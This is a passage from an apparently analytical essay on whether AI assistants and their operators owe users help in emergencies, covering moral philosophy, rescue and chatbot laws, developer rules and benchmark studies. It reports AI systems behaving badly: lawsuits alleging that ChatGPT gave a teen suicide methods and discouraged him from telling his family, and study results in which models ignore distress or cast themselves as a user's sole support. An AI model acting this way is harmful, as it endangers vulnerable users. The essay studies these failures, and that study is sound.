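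It makes more sense to apply Kant's test to the people who decide how the assistant will behave, since they and their children can be in distress. If they adopt the policy that their assistants will ignore emergencies, they have to ask whether they could will that every business did the same. As more businesses put an assistant between themselves and their customers, a world with that policy comes closer to the world without help that Kant says we cannot will. An executive's confidence that she will always have a human being to talk to doesn't exempt her, because Herman's argument concerns the kind of being she is, not how likely she is to need the assistant's help. The best Kantian solution seems to be that the strict requirement falls on people, who meet it partly through the assistant.

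Other grounds for the duty don't depend on the rescuer's needs. Miller thinks there is a duty because the threatened harm is severe and preventing it would burden the rescuer little, and that the duty falls on a particular rescuer because they encountered the person in danger. He mentions the rescuer's own vulnerability only when trying to reassure libertarians, who object that duties to help restrict our freedom. He says the restriction is small and widely shared because anyone might need rescue and anyone might have to provide it. An assistant would always be the rescuer and never the person rescued. That would be unfair to a human being, but an assistant has no free time for the duty to take away.

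Stohr defines indifference as an attitude, so her ban on it needs some adjustment to apply to an AI assistant. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that chatbots imitate the way people talk but lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. If that is right, the assistant can be neither respectful nor indifferent in Stohr's sense, but the operator can be, in the way that Herman thinks an institution can have a motive. Stohr's test for indifference is whether a refusal could come with a sincere apology. If the assistant replied that the company was very sorry about the overdose but that this service dealt only with payments, nobody would believe that the company was sorry, so the operator would clearly fail the test.

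Scanlon's approach also survives the missing-vulnerability argument. The user could reasonably reject a principle that lets companies deploy assistants that ignore a message like this. Under a principle forbidding this, the operator loses only a few seconds of computing, and the assistant has no complaint if nothing can go well or badly for it. Singer's principles apply even more simply, because they concern what we can prevent, whether or not we might need the same help ourselves. The missing-vulnerability argument is therefore an objection to one way of deriving a duty for the assistant itself, and it doesn't excuse the companies.

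### Is a chat a direct encounter?

Miller's account carries over only if the user and the rescuer really meet, which for Miller means that the rescuer sees a person who needs help and the victim sees someone who can give it. In one respect, the customer's chat is closer to this than the car crash is, because the customer has described the danger in writing, while the unconscious man cannot speak. But Miller had doubts even about meetings between two people over the internet, and if van der Rijt and colleagues are right, nobody at the assistant's end could recognise the customer as a person in need.

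Users may nevertheless experience the exchange as an encounter. Mosti, in *‘From Now On, I Choose How to Act’*, argues from the first-person point of view that users of conversational models are, in a certain sense, in a relationship with the chatbot. Van der Rijt and colleagues are more suspicious of people's tendency to treat chatbots as human, and add that companies appear to design chatbots to encourage it. On both views, something in the user's experience resembles an encounter. A person may confide in an assistant because it feels like telling someone.

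The companies' role matters more here than the metaphysics. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Code That Binds Us* that a person who uses a machine is always dealing with its developer too. They imagine a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins to disclose sensitive personal information, expecting emotional support. The developer never offered that support, but it made a product that seemed able to give it. If a business profits from customers' feeling that they are talking to someone, it cannot fairly excuse itself later by saying that they were not.

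Miller's other main condition is that the victim is uniquely vulnerable to the rescuer. A customer who can type can probably also phone for help, so she is not uniquely vulnerable in the strict sense. But she may be confused or frightened, and nobody else may know what she has taken. Miller warns that cases like Frances Kamm's, in which people have arms long enough to reach across India, are a poor guide to the moral world we live in. A company whose assistant can reply instantly on a million customers' phones has a somewhat similar reach, although the assistant can only send messages.

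On Miller's account, someone who meets a victim doesn't end the duty by walking out of earshot, so an operator can't end it by having the assistant close the conversation. But people have no duty to go where they are likely to meet victims. Miller thinks a person who carefully avoids such places is "something of a moral louse" but breaches no duty to anyone he might have saved. An operator that offered customers only a refund button would therefore do them no wrong, at least if it had some other reason for the design. An operator that invites customers to write whatever they like and then ignores a report of an overdose is closer to someone who has already met a victim.

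### The surgeon who never goes home

On Herman's 1984 rules, a rescuer may refuse to meet a true need only to protect true needs of their own. Stohr's surgeon could go on saving patients in a poor country indefinitely, and these rules seemed never to let her leave. She could at least say that she was exhausted or that her own life was slipping away. An AI assistant has no true needs to protect, so it has no such excuse, and having helped a thousand people yesterday doesn't excuse it either. If it bears the duty of mutual aid, it apparently has to help with every true need that it can do anything about.

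This would go far beyond emergencies. A customer asking for a refund may mention that she has been skipping meals to pay her bills. Another may say that he can't read a letter from his landlord. Food is a true need, and Stohr accepts that basic literacy is one too, so the billing assistant would have to help both customers for as long as they needed it, whatever they had come for. If it could also send messages, it would be hard to say why it should wait for hungry people to contact the subscription service instead of looking for them. Under a better rule for people, whether the driver must make another rescue depends on how much it would take from her after what she has already lost. That rule doesn't limit the assistant's duty, because helping never leaves the assistant with less.

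The problem is less severe if the duty belongs to the companies. Their employees get tired and have families, and the operator has a limited budget, so it can refuse to staff a night-time helpline without treating anyone as worthless. But another written reply costs the operator very little, so if the operator's losses were the only limit, the assistant would still have to offer help with almost everything. Most of the limits must therefore come from the burdens or harms the help would impose on users and other people.

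Help can take up users' attention and intrude on their privacy. The woman who skips meals may be glad to hear about a food bank once, but she came for her money, and she may not want her billing service to question her about her diet. Hill treats latitude as room for the helper's own life, so on his view an assistant would have none. On Herman's later view, it would keep whatever discretion it needs to fit the help to the person, including the discretion to stop when she has heard enough.

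Another harm to users is dependence. Herman thinks needing help is more awkward when the helper finds it easy to be generous. We recover our standing through gratitude, by committing ourselves to help in turn when the occasion arises, but with an assistant it never does. Herman allows that an anonymous benefactor can be easier to accept, and owing nothing to a machine might likewise be a relief, but only to someone who doesn't need it every day. Manzini and colleagues warn that users may come to depend on assistants whose developers have made no adequate commitment to meet their needs. They describe users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt that they had lost their best friend when the company withdrew some of its features. A customer who used a billing assistant as a nightly counsellor would come to expect continuing support that the operator has no plan to provide. Herman expects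 helpers to give notice and look for a successor when they stop helping. An operator can do much the same by directing the customer early on to people whose job is to help.

Other customers also bear a burden. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and begins each one by asking whether the customer is safe. If reading and answering the question takes ten seconds, customers lose about 278 hours a day in total. No one loses more time than Fred would by holding the lift doors, so no one has much of a complaint if the question saves a life. Customers would have a stronger complaint if the assistant questioned each of them closely about money, sleep and family to find needs it could meet.

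Harm to bystanders can be much worse. In Dargasz's example, the robot may learn to rank rescue above its obligation not to push people off the bridge. She writes that a robot that then pushes one person into the water to save another is "arguably" reasoning soundly. Many people will disagree, and a Kantian will say that the duty not to harm the person on the bridge comes first. The example is a good reason not to make rescue an assistant's highest rule merely because the assistant loses nothing by helping. A human rescuer's fear of injury sometimes protects other people, as when it keeps her from driving recklessly to reach a victim. An assistant has no such fear, so its designers have to state what it may not do to others.

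The customer's original request can also limit what the assistant does for someone else. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests this kind of limit in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A vehicle that can carry two people has to reach John, its assigned victim, before his time runs out, and may meet other victims on the way. The "utilitarian" version of the software earns 100 points for each person it rescues and 50 for each person on board, and loses 100 for each death, with deductions for time and danger. In the paper's illustration, it turns aside to pick up Sheila, and John dies. It compares its present score only with its score once Sheila is on board, so it doesn't count John's later death. The "dutiful" version turns aside only if it can still save John. It leaves Sheila, rescues John and then picks up a third victim, Max. In the experiments, this version completed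 a high proportion of its assigned rescues and still saved other people.

These limits come from the other victims, a ban on entering dangerous areas and the commitment to John, not from anything the vehicle might lose. But the commitment deserves so much weight only because John would die if it were broken. If a customer's refund offer expired at midnight, the same rule would require the billing assistant to finish the refund before responding to the overdose. The operator is obliged to return the money as promised, and the customer may need that money badly. But she can still claim it next week if the operator extends the deadline, whereas the advice to call an ambulance may be useless by then.

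## What do laws and developers already make compulsory?

A driver who leaves an unconscious man in a crashed car commits a crime in Germany and Belgium, but not in most of the United States if she didn't cause the crash and has no special responsibility for him. Legislators disagree about rescue much as Miller and Caplan disagree about whether anyone may force a rescuer to act. Legislators agree more about chatbots. California and New York, which have no general law requiring passers-by to help, now require some companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

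### Countries that punish a failure to rescue

Section 323c of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime not to help in an accident, common danger or emergency when help is necessary and one can reasonably expect it of the person, in particular because she can help without considerable danger to herself and without neglecting other important duties. The penalty is a fine or up to one year in prison. The offence requires intent, so someone who never noticed the victim is not guilty.

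In 2016 an elderly man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, and several customers walked round him to use the cash machines. He later died. Three of the customers told the court that they had taken him for a homeless man sleeping there. The court rejected this defence and fined them between 2,400 and 3,600 euros, according to Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*. Hill's first kind of latitude, the room to judge whether a principle applies, didn't excuse people who could easily have checked. The prosecutors didn't have to show that help would have saved the man, because the offence is failing to help.

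The overdose raises a further question in German law, since the customer may have wanted to die. Suicide is not a crime there, and Lorenz (2019) remarks in *Criminal Liability of Third Parties with Regard to Free-Responsible Suicide* that no modern German jurist argues that it should be. The Federal Court of Justice has nonetheless long treated a suicide attempt as an accident under section 323c. In 2019 it upheld the acquittals of two doctors who had not tried to save patients who had freely decided to die, because nobody could reasonably expect the doctors to override that decision. A refund clerk could hardly rely on this ruling, because she would not know whether the customer had decided to die or how the customer had reached that decision.

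Article 422bis of the Belgian Penal Code of 1867 applies to anyone who fails to help, or get help for, a person in grave danger, whether he saw the danger himself or heard about it from someone asking him to step in. It applies only if he could have acted without serious danger to himself or others. If he only heard about the danger, he has a defence when the circumstances could have led him to think the call was not serious or that helping would be risky. The penalty is eight days to one year in prison, a fine of 50 to 500 euros before surcharges, or both, and the maximum prison term rises to two years when the victim is a child or otherwise vulnerable. A bill before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2025) gave 8 April 2026 as the date a new Penal Code would come into force, so this numbering and these penalties belong to the older code.

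A person who tries to help but makes a mistake is in a different position from one who refuses to help. Colette-Basecqz, in *L'erreur fautive de diagnostic n'est pas assimilable à l'abstention coupable*, comments on a Belgian prosecution after which the victim's side sought a conviction under article 422bis. As her title indicates, a faulty diagnosis is not the same as a culpable refusal to help.

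Other countries set different thresholds and penalties. Article 128 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) applies when the victim is in immediate danger of death or when the person who fails to help caused the injury, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. The article also makes it an offence to hinder others from helping. The Dutch offence also concerns people in danger of death, while French courts can impose up to five years in prison for failing to assist someone in danger.

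The thresholds in these laws are close to Scanlon's. The danger must be grave, and the law requires only what one can reasonably expect of the helper, given the burden on her. A court can expect a driver to miss a play, but not to risk serious injury. None of the provisions excuses someone because she helped yesterday, although a judge might consider how exhausted the driver was by the fourth car. The German exception for other important duties would help the man catching a plane to a famine more than Sticker's violinist.

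All these offences require a person who knows about the danger. If a human clerk in Belgium reads the customer's message about the overdose, which asks for help, and simply closes the ticket, she may have committed an offence, because the article also covers danger that she learns of from a description. If the assistant handles the message and nobody at the business reads it until the following week, probably nobody is guilty, because nobody knew. German criminal law doesn't apply to companies in any case. Belgian criminal law does, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the company knew. By replacing the clerk, the business has removed a protection that the customer used to have, though nobody decided to remove it.

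### The common-law rule and its exceptions

The common law, which most English-speaking countries inherited from England, imposes no general duty to rescue. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, states that realising someone needs your help does not by itself oblige you to give it. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a Pennsylvania man allegedly urged a visitor to jump into a deep trench of water and then let him drown. The state's highest court held that he had no legal duty to pull the visitor out.

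Even where the law imposes no general duty to rescue, some people must help. A person who caused the danger must usually try to limit the harm. Parents must protect their children, and innkeepers and carriers must take reasonable steps to protect guests and passengers. Anyone who takes charge of a helpless person must use reasonable care and not leave them worse off. A contract can also create a duty to rescue, as it does for a lifeguard.

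Two of these exceptions might apply to an AI assistant. A business that opens its premises to the public has to give reasonable first aid to a customer who falls ill there, at least until others can take over. A lawyer could argue that a chat window open to customers is like a shop, though the older cases concern land and people physically present on it. The rule on taking charge fits a companion chatbot better, since a company whose product has spent weeks encouraging a user to confide in it can't easily claim to be a bystander.

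A few American states have changed the basic rule by statute. In Vermont, a person who knows that someone else faces grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance if she can do so without endangering herself or interfering with important duties to others, unless others are already helping. The fine is at most $100, so the law is mainly a statement of what people owe each other. Minnesota and Rhode Island impose similar duties on people at the scene of an emergency. Calling the police or an ambulance can be enough in Minnesota. A person who does nothing in Rhode Island faces up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $500. In Wisconsin, a witness to a crime who knows that the victim is exposed to bodily harm must help or summon help. Ohio and some other states require people to report certain crimes but not to assist the victims.

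The Minnesota and Rhode Island laws apply to people "at the scene" of an emergency, so they would be difficult to apply even to a human clerk who learned of an overdose by message. Vermont's law does not contain those words. But all three laws, like the European ones, are written for a person who knows that someone is in danger.

### Chatbot laws

New York was the first state to require companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, to respond when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) bars anyone from operating an AI companion unless it has a protocol with "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. When the system detects such an expression,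 it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 line. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund.

According to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what is "reasonable" beyond referring the user to a crisis service. Companies therefore have latitude in how they look for danger, but they must respond once they find it.

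California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must prevent its companion chatbot from engaging with users unless it maintains a protocol against producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. The positive duty to help is therefore part of a rule about harmful output, which is an odd place for it because a chatbot could avoid harmful content by changing the subject without making the user any safer.

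The operator must also publish its protocol. From July 2027 it must report every year how many referrals it issued, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The referral count will be useful, but it won't include at-risk users whom a chatbot missed.

Neither law covers the billing assistant. California excludes a bot "used only for customer service", and New York's definition has a similar exception, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). If the customer described the overdose to a companion app, the app's operator would have to refer her to a crisis service. When she tells the billing assistant, her need is the same and helping takes the same effort, but neither law requires its operator to refer her. The exemption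 is sensible for the laws' other rules, such as periodic reminders that the companion is not human, but it makes little sense for a referral that takes a few seconds.

General assistants are harder to classify. California's definition depends on whether a system is capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* concludes that tutoring systems and general-purpose chatbots could fall under it even if companionship is not their main purpose. New York's definition covers only systems that actually retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. An assistant without memory between sessions might therefore fall outside New York's law even if a user confided in it for hours.

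Both laws also cover only suicide and self-harm. New York defines self-harm as *intentional* self-injury, so a user who had confused two bottles of pills would not trigger the required referral. Neither would a user with chest pains, or one hiding from a violent partner. A rescue statute such as Germany's covers every accident but, unlike the chatbot laws, applies only when a person knows about the emergency.

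### The laws of 2026

Other states soon passed similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, though it lists only eleven. It found that all of them require a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. The laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats of harm to other people.

Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, extends the protocol to eating disorders. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the operator must use reasonable methods to identify expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, provide "automated or human-mediated responses" with a referral, and take reasonable measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that including eating disorders makes it harder to tell danger from an ordinary question about nutrition,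 and that companies may restrict too much as a result.

Oregon's law, in force from the same date, also covers users who keep talking about suicide after they receive the referral, which the earlier laws don't. It requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide how the companion then "provides additional intervention," but doesn't define the intervention. The Future of Privacy Forum treats this as a troubling ambiguity, and for a company's lawyers it is. But it also resembles the latitude that Herman defends, in which the helper chooses the means because a fitting response depends on the person.

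California went further for children with Senate Bill 1119, or "Adam's Law", which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It replaces the earlier law's special rules for users known to be minors with a much longer set, and keeps the referral rule for all users. Most of the new duties apply from 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

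The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets two levels of response. If a child expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator's protocol must provide timely support with a clear referral. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would risk serious harm to the child), give the child a way to connect directly with a crisis line, or do both.

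The same law requires operators to take reasonable measures to ensure that a chatbot does not discourage a child from sharing safety concerns with a suitable adult or professional, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules protect the child's other sources of help and resemble the Swiss offence of hindering other rescuers. They may matter more than the referral, since a chatbot that gives a teenager a hotline number while telling him that nobody else understands him undermines its own advice. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue.

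An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a bill that would have a "human moderator" review each credible expression of crisis and decide what the operator should do next. Older rescue laws depend on a person who knows of the danger, and the bill would restore that person, though at a much higher cost than an automatic referral. In June 2026, New York lawmakers passed a bill that, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), would impose some of the country's strictest limits on how chatbots discuss mental health with minors.

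### What the lawsuits allege

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that August. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, which he used. They also allege that it discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but nobody ended the conversations. His father told Congress that a homework helper had "gradually turned itself into a confidant, and then a suicide coach", as quoted in CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

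OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. No court has decided which account is right. OpenAI later publicly supported Adam's Law.

If OpenAI's count is accurate, ChatGPT gave more than 100 referrals of the kind that California and New York now require from a companion chatbot when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The count does little to show that a referral is enough help. The first may be what a person needs, but by the fiftieth it should be clear that they aren't going to use the number. A friend would by then try something else. Oregon's rule on additional intervention comes closest to requiring this, and Adam's Law requires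 it only once the operator has found an imminent threat.

The Raines mainly claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, that its makers failed to warn people about it, and that it contributed to their son's death. This avoids the common-law rule that bystanders have no duty to rescue, just as the manufacturer of a car with bad brakes cannot defend itself by saying it had no duty to rescue pedestrians. But the argument depends on showing that the product made things worse, so it would be much weaker against an assistant that answered a suicidal message with only a polite refusal.

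Seven lawsuits making similar claims against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths by suicide. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT talked with him for hours on his last night, affirming his plans, before it offered a hotline number. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and guide people towards real-world support.

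In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son Sewell Setzer died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go forward and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered what the company should have done when Sewell wrote about suicide.

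State governments have also begun to sue. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT tells children how to harm themselves. Like the families, these states chiefly accuse the companies of causing harm. Suits that blame a company for failing to warn someone else rest on a different duty.

### What developers write for their own models

Developers have adopted rules that apply to more kinds of emergency than the statutes do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. It lets operators restrict Claude to certain tasks, so the subscription business may tell a Claude-based assistant to discuss only payments and refunds. But operators may not turn Claude against its users' interests, and the constitution lists several things Claude should do regardless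 of the operator's instructions. These include telling users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and it should also "point them to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk".

This second rule settles most of the billing case. It applies to accidental overdoses and heart attacks as well as suicide, and it makes no exception for customer service. The rule requires only emergency information, so the assistant must direct the customer to an ambulance, but the operator decides what else to offer and can prevent the assistant from becoming her counsellor. This limit answers the worry about the surgeon who never goes home.

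Claude's duty to point people to emergency services overrides the operator's wishes, but it isn't one of the constitution's absolute rules. Anthropic separately lists a few "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties, which Claude must respect whatever the arguments on the other side. These restrict what Claude itself does and don't require it to prevent other people from doing the same things. Kantian ethics similarly treats duties to refrain as absolute but not the duty to help, however strict that duty may be in a particular case.

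Some other behaviour is only a default. Claude ordinarily suggests professional help when someone discusses personal struggles, but the user may ask it to stop if there are no signs of risk. This follows the distinction between emergencies and ordinary kindness. A woman who wants to complain about her sister can ask Claude not to mention therapists, but she can't turn off its response to a threat to her life.

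OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Rules at the highest level, called "root", override anything operators (whom OpenAI calls developers) or users ask for. Lower rules are defaults that one or both of them can change. In the editions from late 2025, the rule "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania" is at the root level. Under this rule, the model should also give a user with suicidal thoughts room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where appropriate. A neighbouring rule, "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", covers users who indicate that they have harmed, or are about to harm, themselves or someone else. The model should express concern and provide information about how to get help.

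In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under eighteen that put their safety ahead of other goals. Under these principles, the model should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line when there are signs of imminent risk.

The word "try" in OpenAI's heading is appropriate because a model can't ensure that a person survives. A rule that required this would either be impossible to follow or push the model towards extreme measures. The model can, however, always give the advice. The rule requires the model to make an attempt but leaves the form of the attempt open, which matches Hope's description of an essential obligation under an imperfect duty.

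Under Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app, Gemini should not produce content that encourages or enables dangerous activities, including instructions for suicide and other self-harm. This is a prohibition, so a model could comply by declining to answer. An assistant that followed only this kind of rule would withhold suicide methods but might also fail to give a suicidal user a crisis line number.

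The table sorts the main rules by Hill's three kinds of latitude. A rule counts as strict if it leaves no choice of occasion.

| Rule | Trigger | What it requires | Strict or optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German section 323c | Accident or emergency; help is necessary and reasonable to expect | Help from any person who knows | Strict, with a choice of means |
| New York companion law | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect; referral to a crisis service | Strict on referral, latitude in detection |
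| California SB 243 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Notice with a referral | Strict |
| Oregon SB 1546 | User continues after a referral | "Additional intervention" based on clinical practice | Strict that something more happens, open as to what |
| California SB 1119 | Operator finds a credible and imminent threat to a child | Parent notice or direct access to a crisis line | Strict, with a choice between the two |
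| Anthropic, risk to life | Life is at risk | Emergency services or basic safety information | Strict against operators, but not a hard constraint |
| Anthropic, personal struggles | User discusses difficulties without signs of risk | Suggestion of professional help | Default that the user can switch off |
| OpenAI, self-harm | User has thoughts of suicide or self-harm | No encouragement; support and crisis resources | Strict against operators and users, with latitude in wording |
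| Google, dangerous activities | Request for instructions or encouragement | No harmful content | Strict prohibition, no duty to help |

The companion-chatbot laws in California and New York exempt the service the billing customer is using, and the rescue laws apply only if a person knew about her message. Her best protection is the developer's own rules for its models, which the developer can rewrite at any time and which she has no obvious way to enforce. A legislature could close this gap by applying the referral rule to every assistant that accepts free text from the public, including customer service assistants. At least one developer already tells its models to give emergency information regardless of operators' instructions, so complying would cost many operators almost nothing.

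## How well do assistants recognise and answer emergencies?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules protect users only if the models follow them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. About one message in 2,000 contains an explicit or implicit sign of suicidal thoughts. Around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and some people belong to both groups.

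OpenAI warns that these figures are initial estimates and may change significantly. Such conversations are so rare that OpenAI has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of them, so the figures may include people who were in no danger. The weekly figure also omits anyone who gave only indirect signs of suicidal intent, and OpenAI did not estimate how many users face other dangers, such as a heart attack or a violent partner.

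Surveys suggest that many more people turn to assistants with less acute problems. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey for Mental Health UK in which 37% of 2,000 UK adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of those users had used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated app. In an American survey, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used an assistant for mental health advice, rising to 22% among those aged 18 to 21. Laws that cover only companion chatbots may therefore miss many of the people who need help.

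### Danger that emerges gradually

The billing customer states the danger outright, which makes it easy to recognise. Peart and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested a harder case. They wrote a conversation of 21 messages in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five passing remarks that together suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the depression version, the user mentions poor sleep, poor appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawing from other people. The remarks came either one at a time, about five messages apart, or all together in the last message, with everything else kept the same.

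Three mental health support workers from a community service in London helped write the remarks at three levels of seriousness, which made nine scenarios. Two of them then separately rated how strongly an assistant should respond in each, on a scale from gently suggesting support to putting the user's task aside. In June and July 2026 the researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and compared the reply to the last message in each with the milder of the two workers' ratings.

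| Model | Suggested support, remarks together | Suggested support, remarks spread out | Met the workers' standard, together | Met the workers' standard, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |

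All six models responded more weakly when the remarks were spread out. Grok 4.3 ignored the user's distress altogether in 1% of conversations when the remarks came together and in 57% when they were spread out. GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but almost never as firmly as the support workers wanted. Only one worker, in one scenario, would have accepted a milder reply because the remarks came gradually.

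Whether GPT-5.5's 3% is as bad as it looks depends on how far we trust the judgement of two people from one service. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, but Peart and colleagues also cite a study in which three psychiatrists agreed poorly about chatbots' replies because they differed over whether to put safety, engagement or cultural context first. The fall from 59% to 3% is harder to dismiss, because the workers applied almost the same standard to both kinds of conversation. A Claude model graded all the replies, including those of the two Claude models that did best. One of the researchers graded 80 replies herself, and her grades closely matched the model's, though a grader from another company would have been more reassuring.

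The fixed script also limits what this test can show. If a model asks how the user is feeling, the next scripted message is still about dinner. A real person might answer, and the model might then respond much more firmly.

Professionals also miss this kind of danger. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the final contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, although many had known risk factors. Many people with the same risk factors survive, so the staff were not necessarily careless. But we can't expect an assistant to catch every case from a few remarks when trained staff who meet patients face to face so often judge the risk to be low.

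### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

When a crisis is clear, most current models recognise it but often leave out part of the response. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Scale AI, uses 718 short conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. For each conversation, they also finalised a checklist first drafted by an AI model, with about ten items weighted by importance. Three AI models marked the replies of 25 models against these checklists.

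The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best with 88.4%. The clinicians' own example answers earned 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist while preparing them. Models did best on the items about what to avoid. The median model met 98% of the items on not moralising and 95% of those on avoiding harmful content, but 83% of those on recognising the crisis, 70% of those on directing the user to practical help, and only 46% of those on calming the situation.

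Rein and colleagues emphasise that in 35.3% of the conversations in which a model did everything required to recognise the crisis, it then missed at least one item about getting help. Most of these replies still pointed the user to some kind of human help, but in 5.5% of these cases, or about 2% of all the crises that models fully recognised, the model never mentioned any. The markers counted only the last reply, so some of the missing items, such as a hotline number, may have appeared earlier in the conversation.

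Chatbots also often fail to ask users directly whether they are at risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on several aspects of safety. They found a failure with high potential for harm in only 4 of their 270 ratings on noticing possible risk, but in 144 of the 270 on confirming it, because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A friend who suspected something would usually ask, and would use the answer to judge how urgently to act.

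Few of these studies compare models with people. Peart and colleagues cite one earlier test in which models and sixteen therapists responded to the same short descriptions of psychiatric symptoms. The models responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, and the therapists 7% of the time.

### When the user refuses help

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Six of the chatbots were released while the study was under way. At the start of each conversation, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, which ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

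Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, and did so in its first reply 99.7% of the time. Almost all of these first recommendations named a specific service. Current models therefore do very well on the narrow duty that California and New York impose on companion chatbots.

After the user's first refusal, the chatbots behaved very differently. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, so it almost always stopped as soon as the user first declined. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. The researchers could not tell why, though the companies may have wanted their models to nag less.

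When a user who had spoken of suicide said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked whether the user was safe. The four Claude models asked this in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, so they had not dropped the subject, even though a count of referrals alone would suggest they had. But the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Programmes that train ordinary people to respond to a suicidal person teach them to connect the person with help, not to become the main source of it.

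Gemini 3.7 Flash had the opposite fault. It kept recommending help after the user changed the subject, but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of those replies. GPT-5.6 Luna did both, recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals and asking about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

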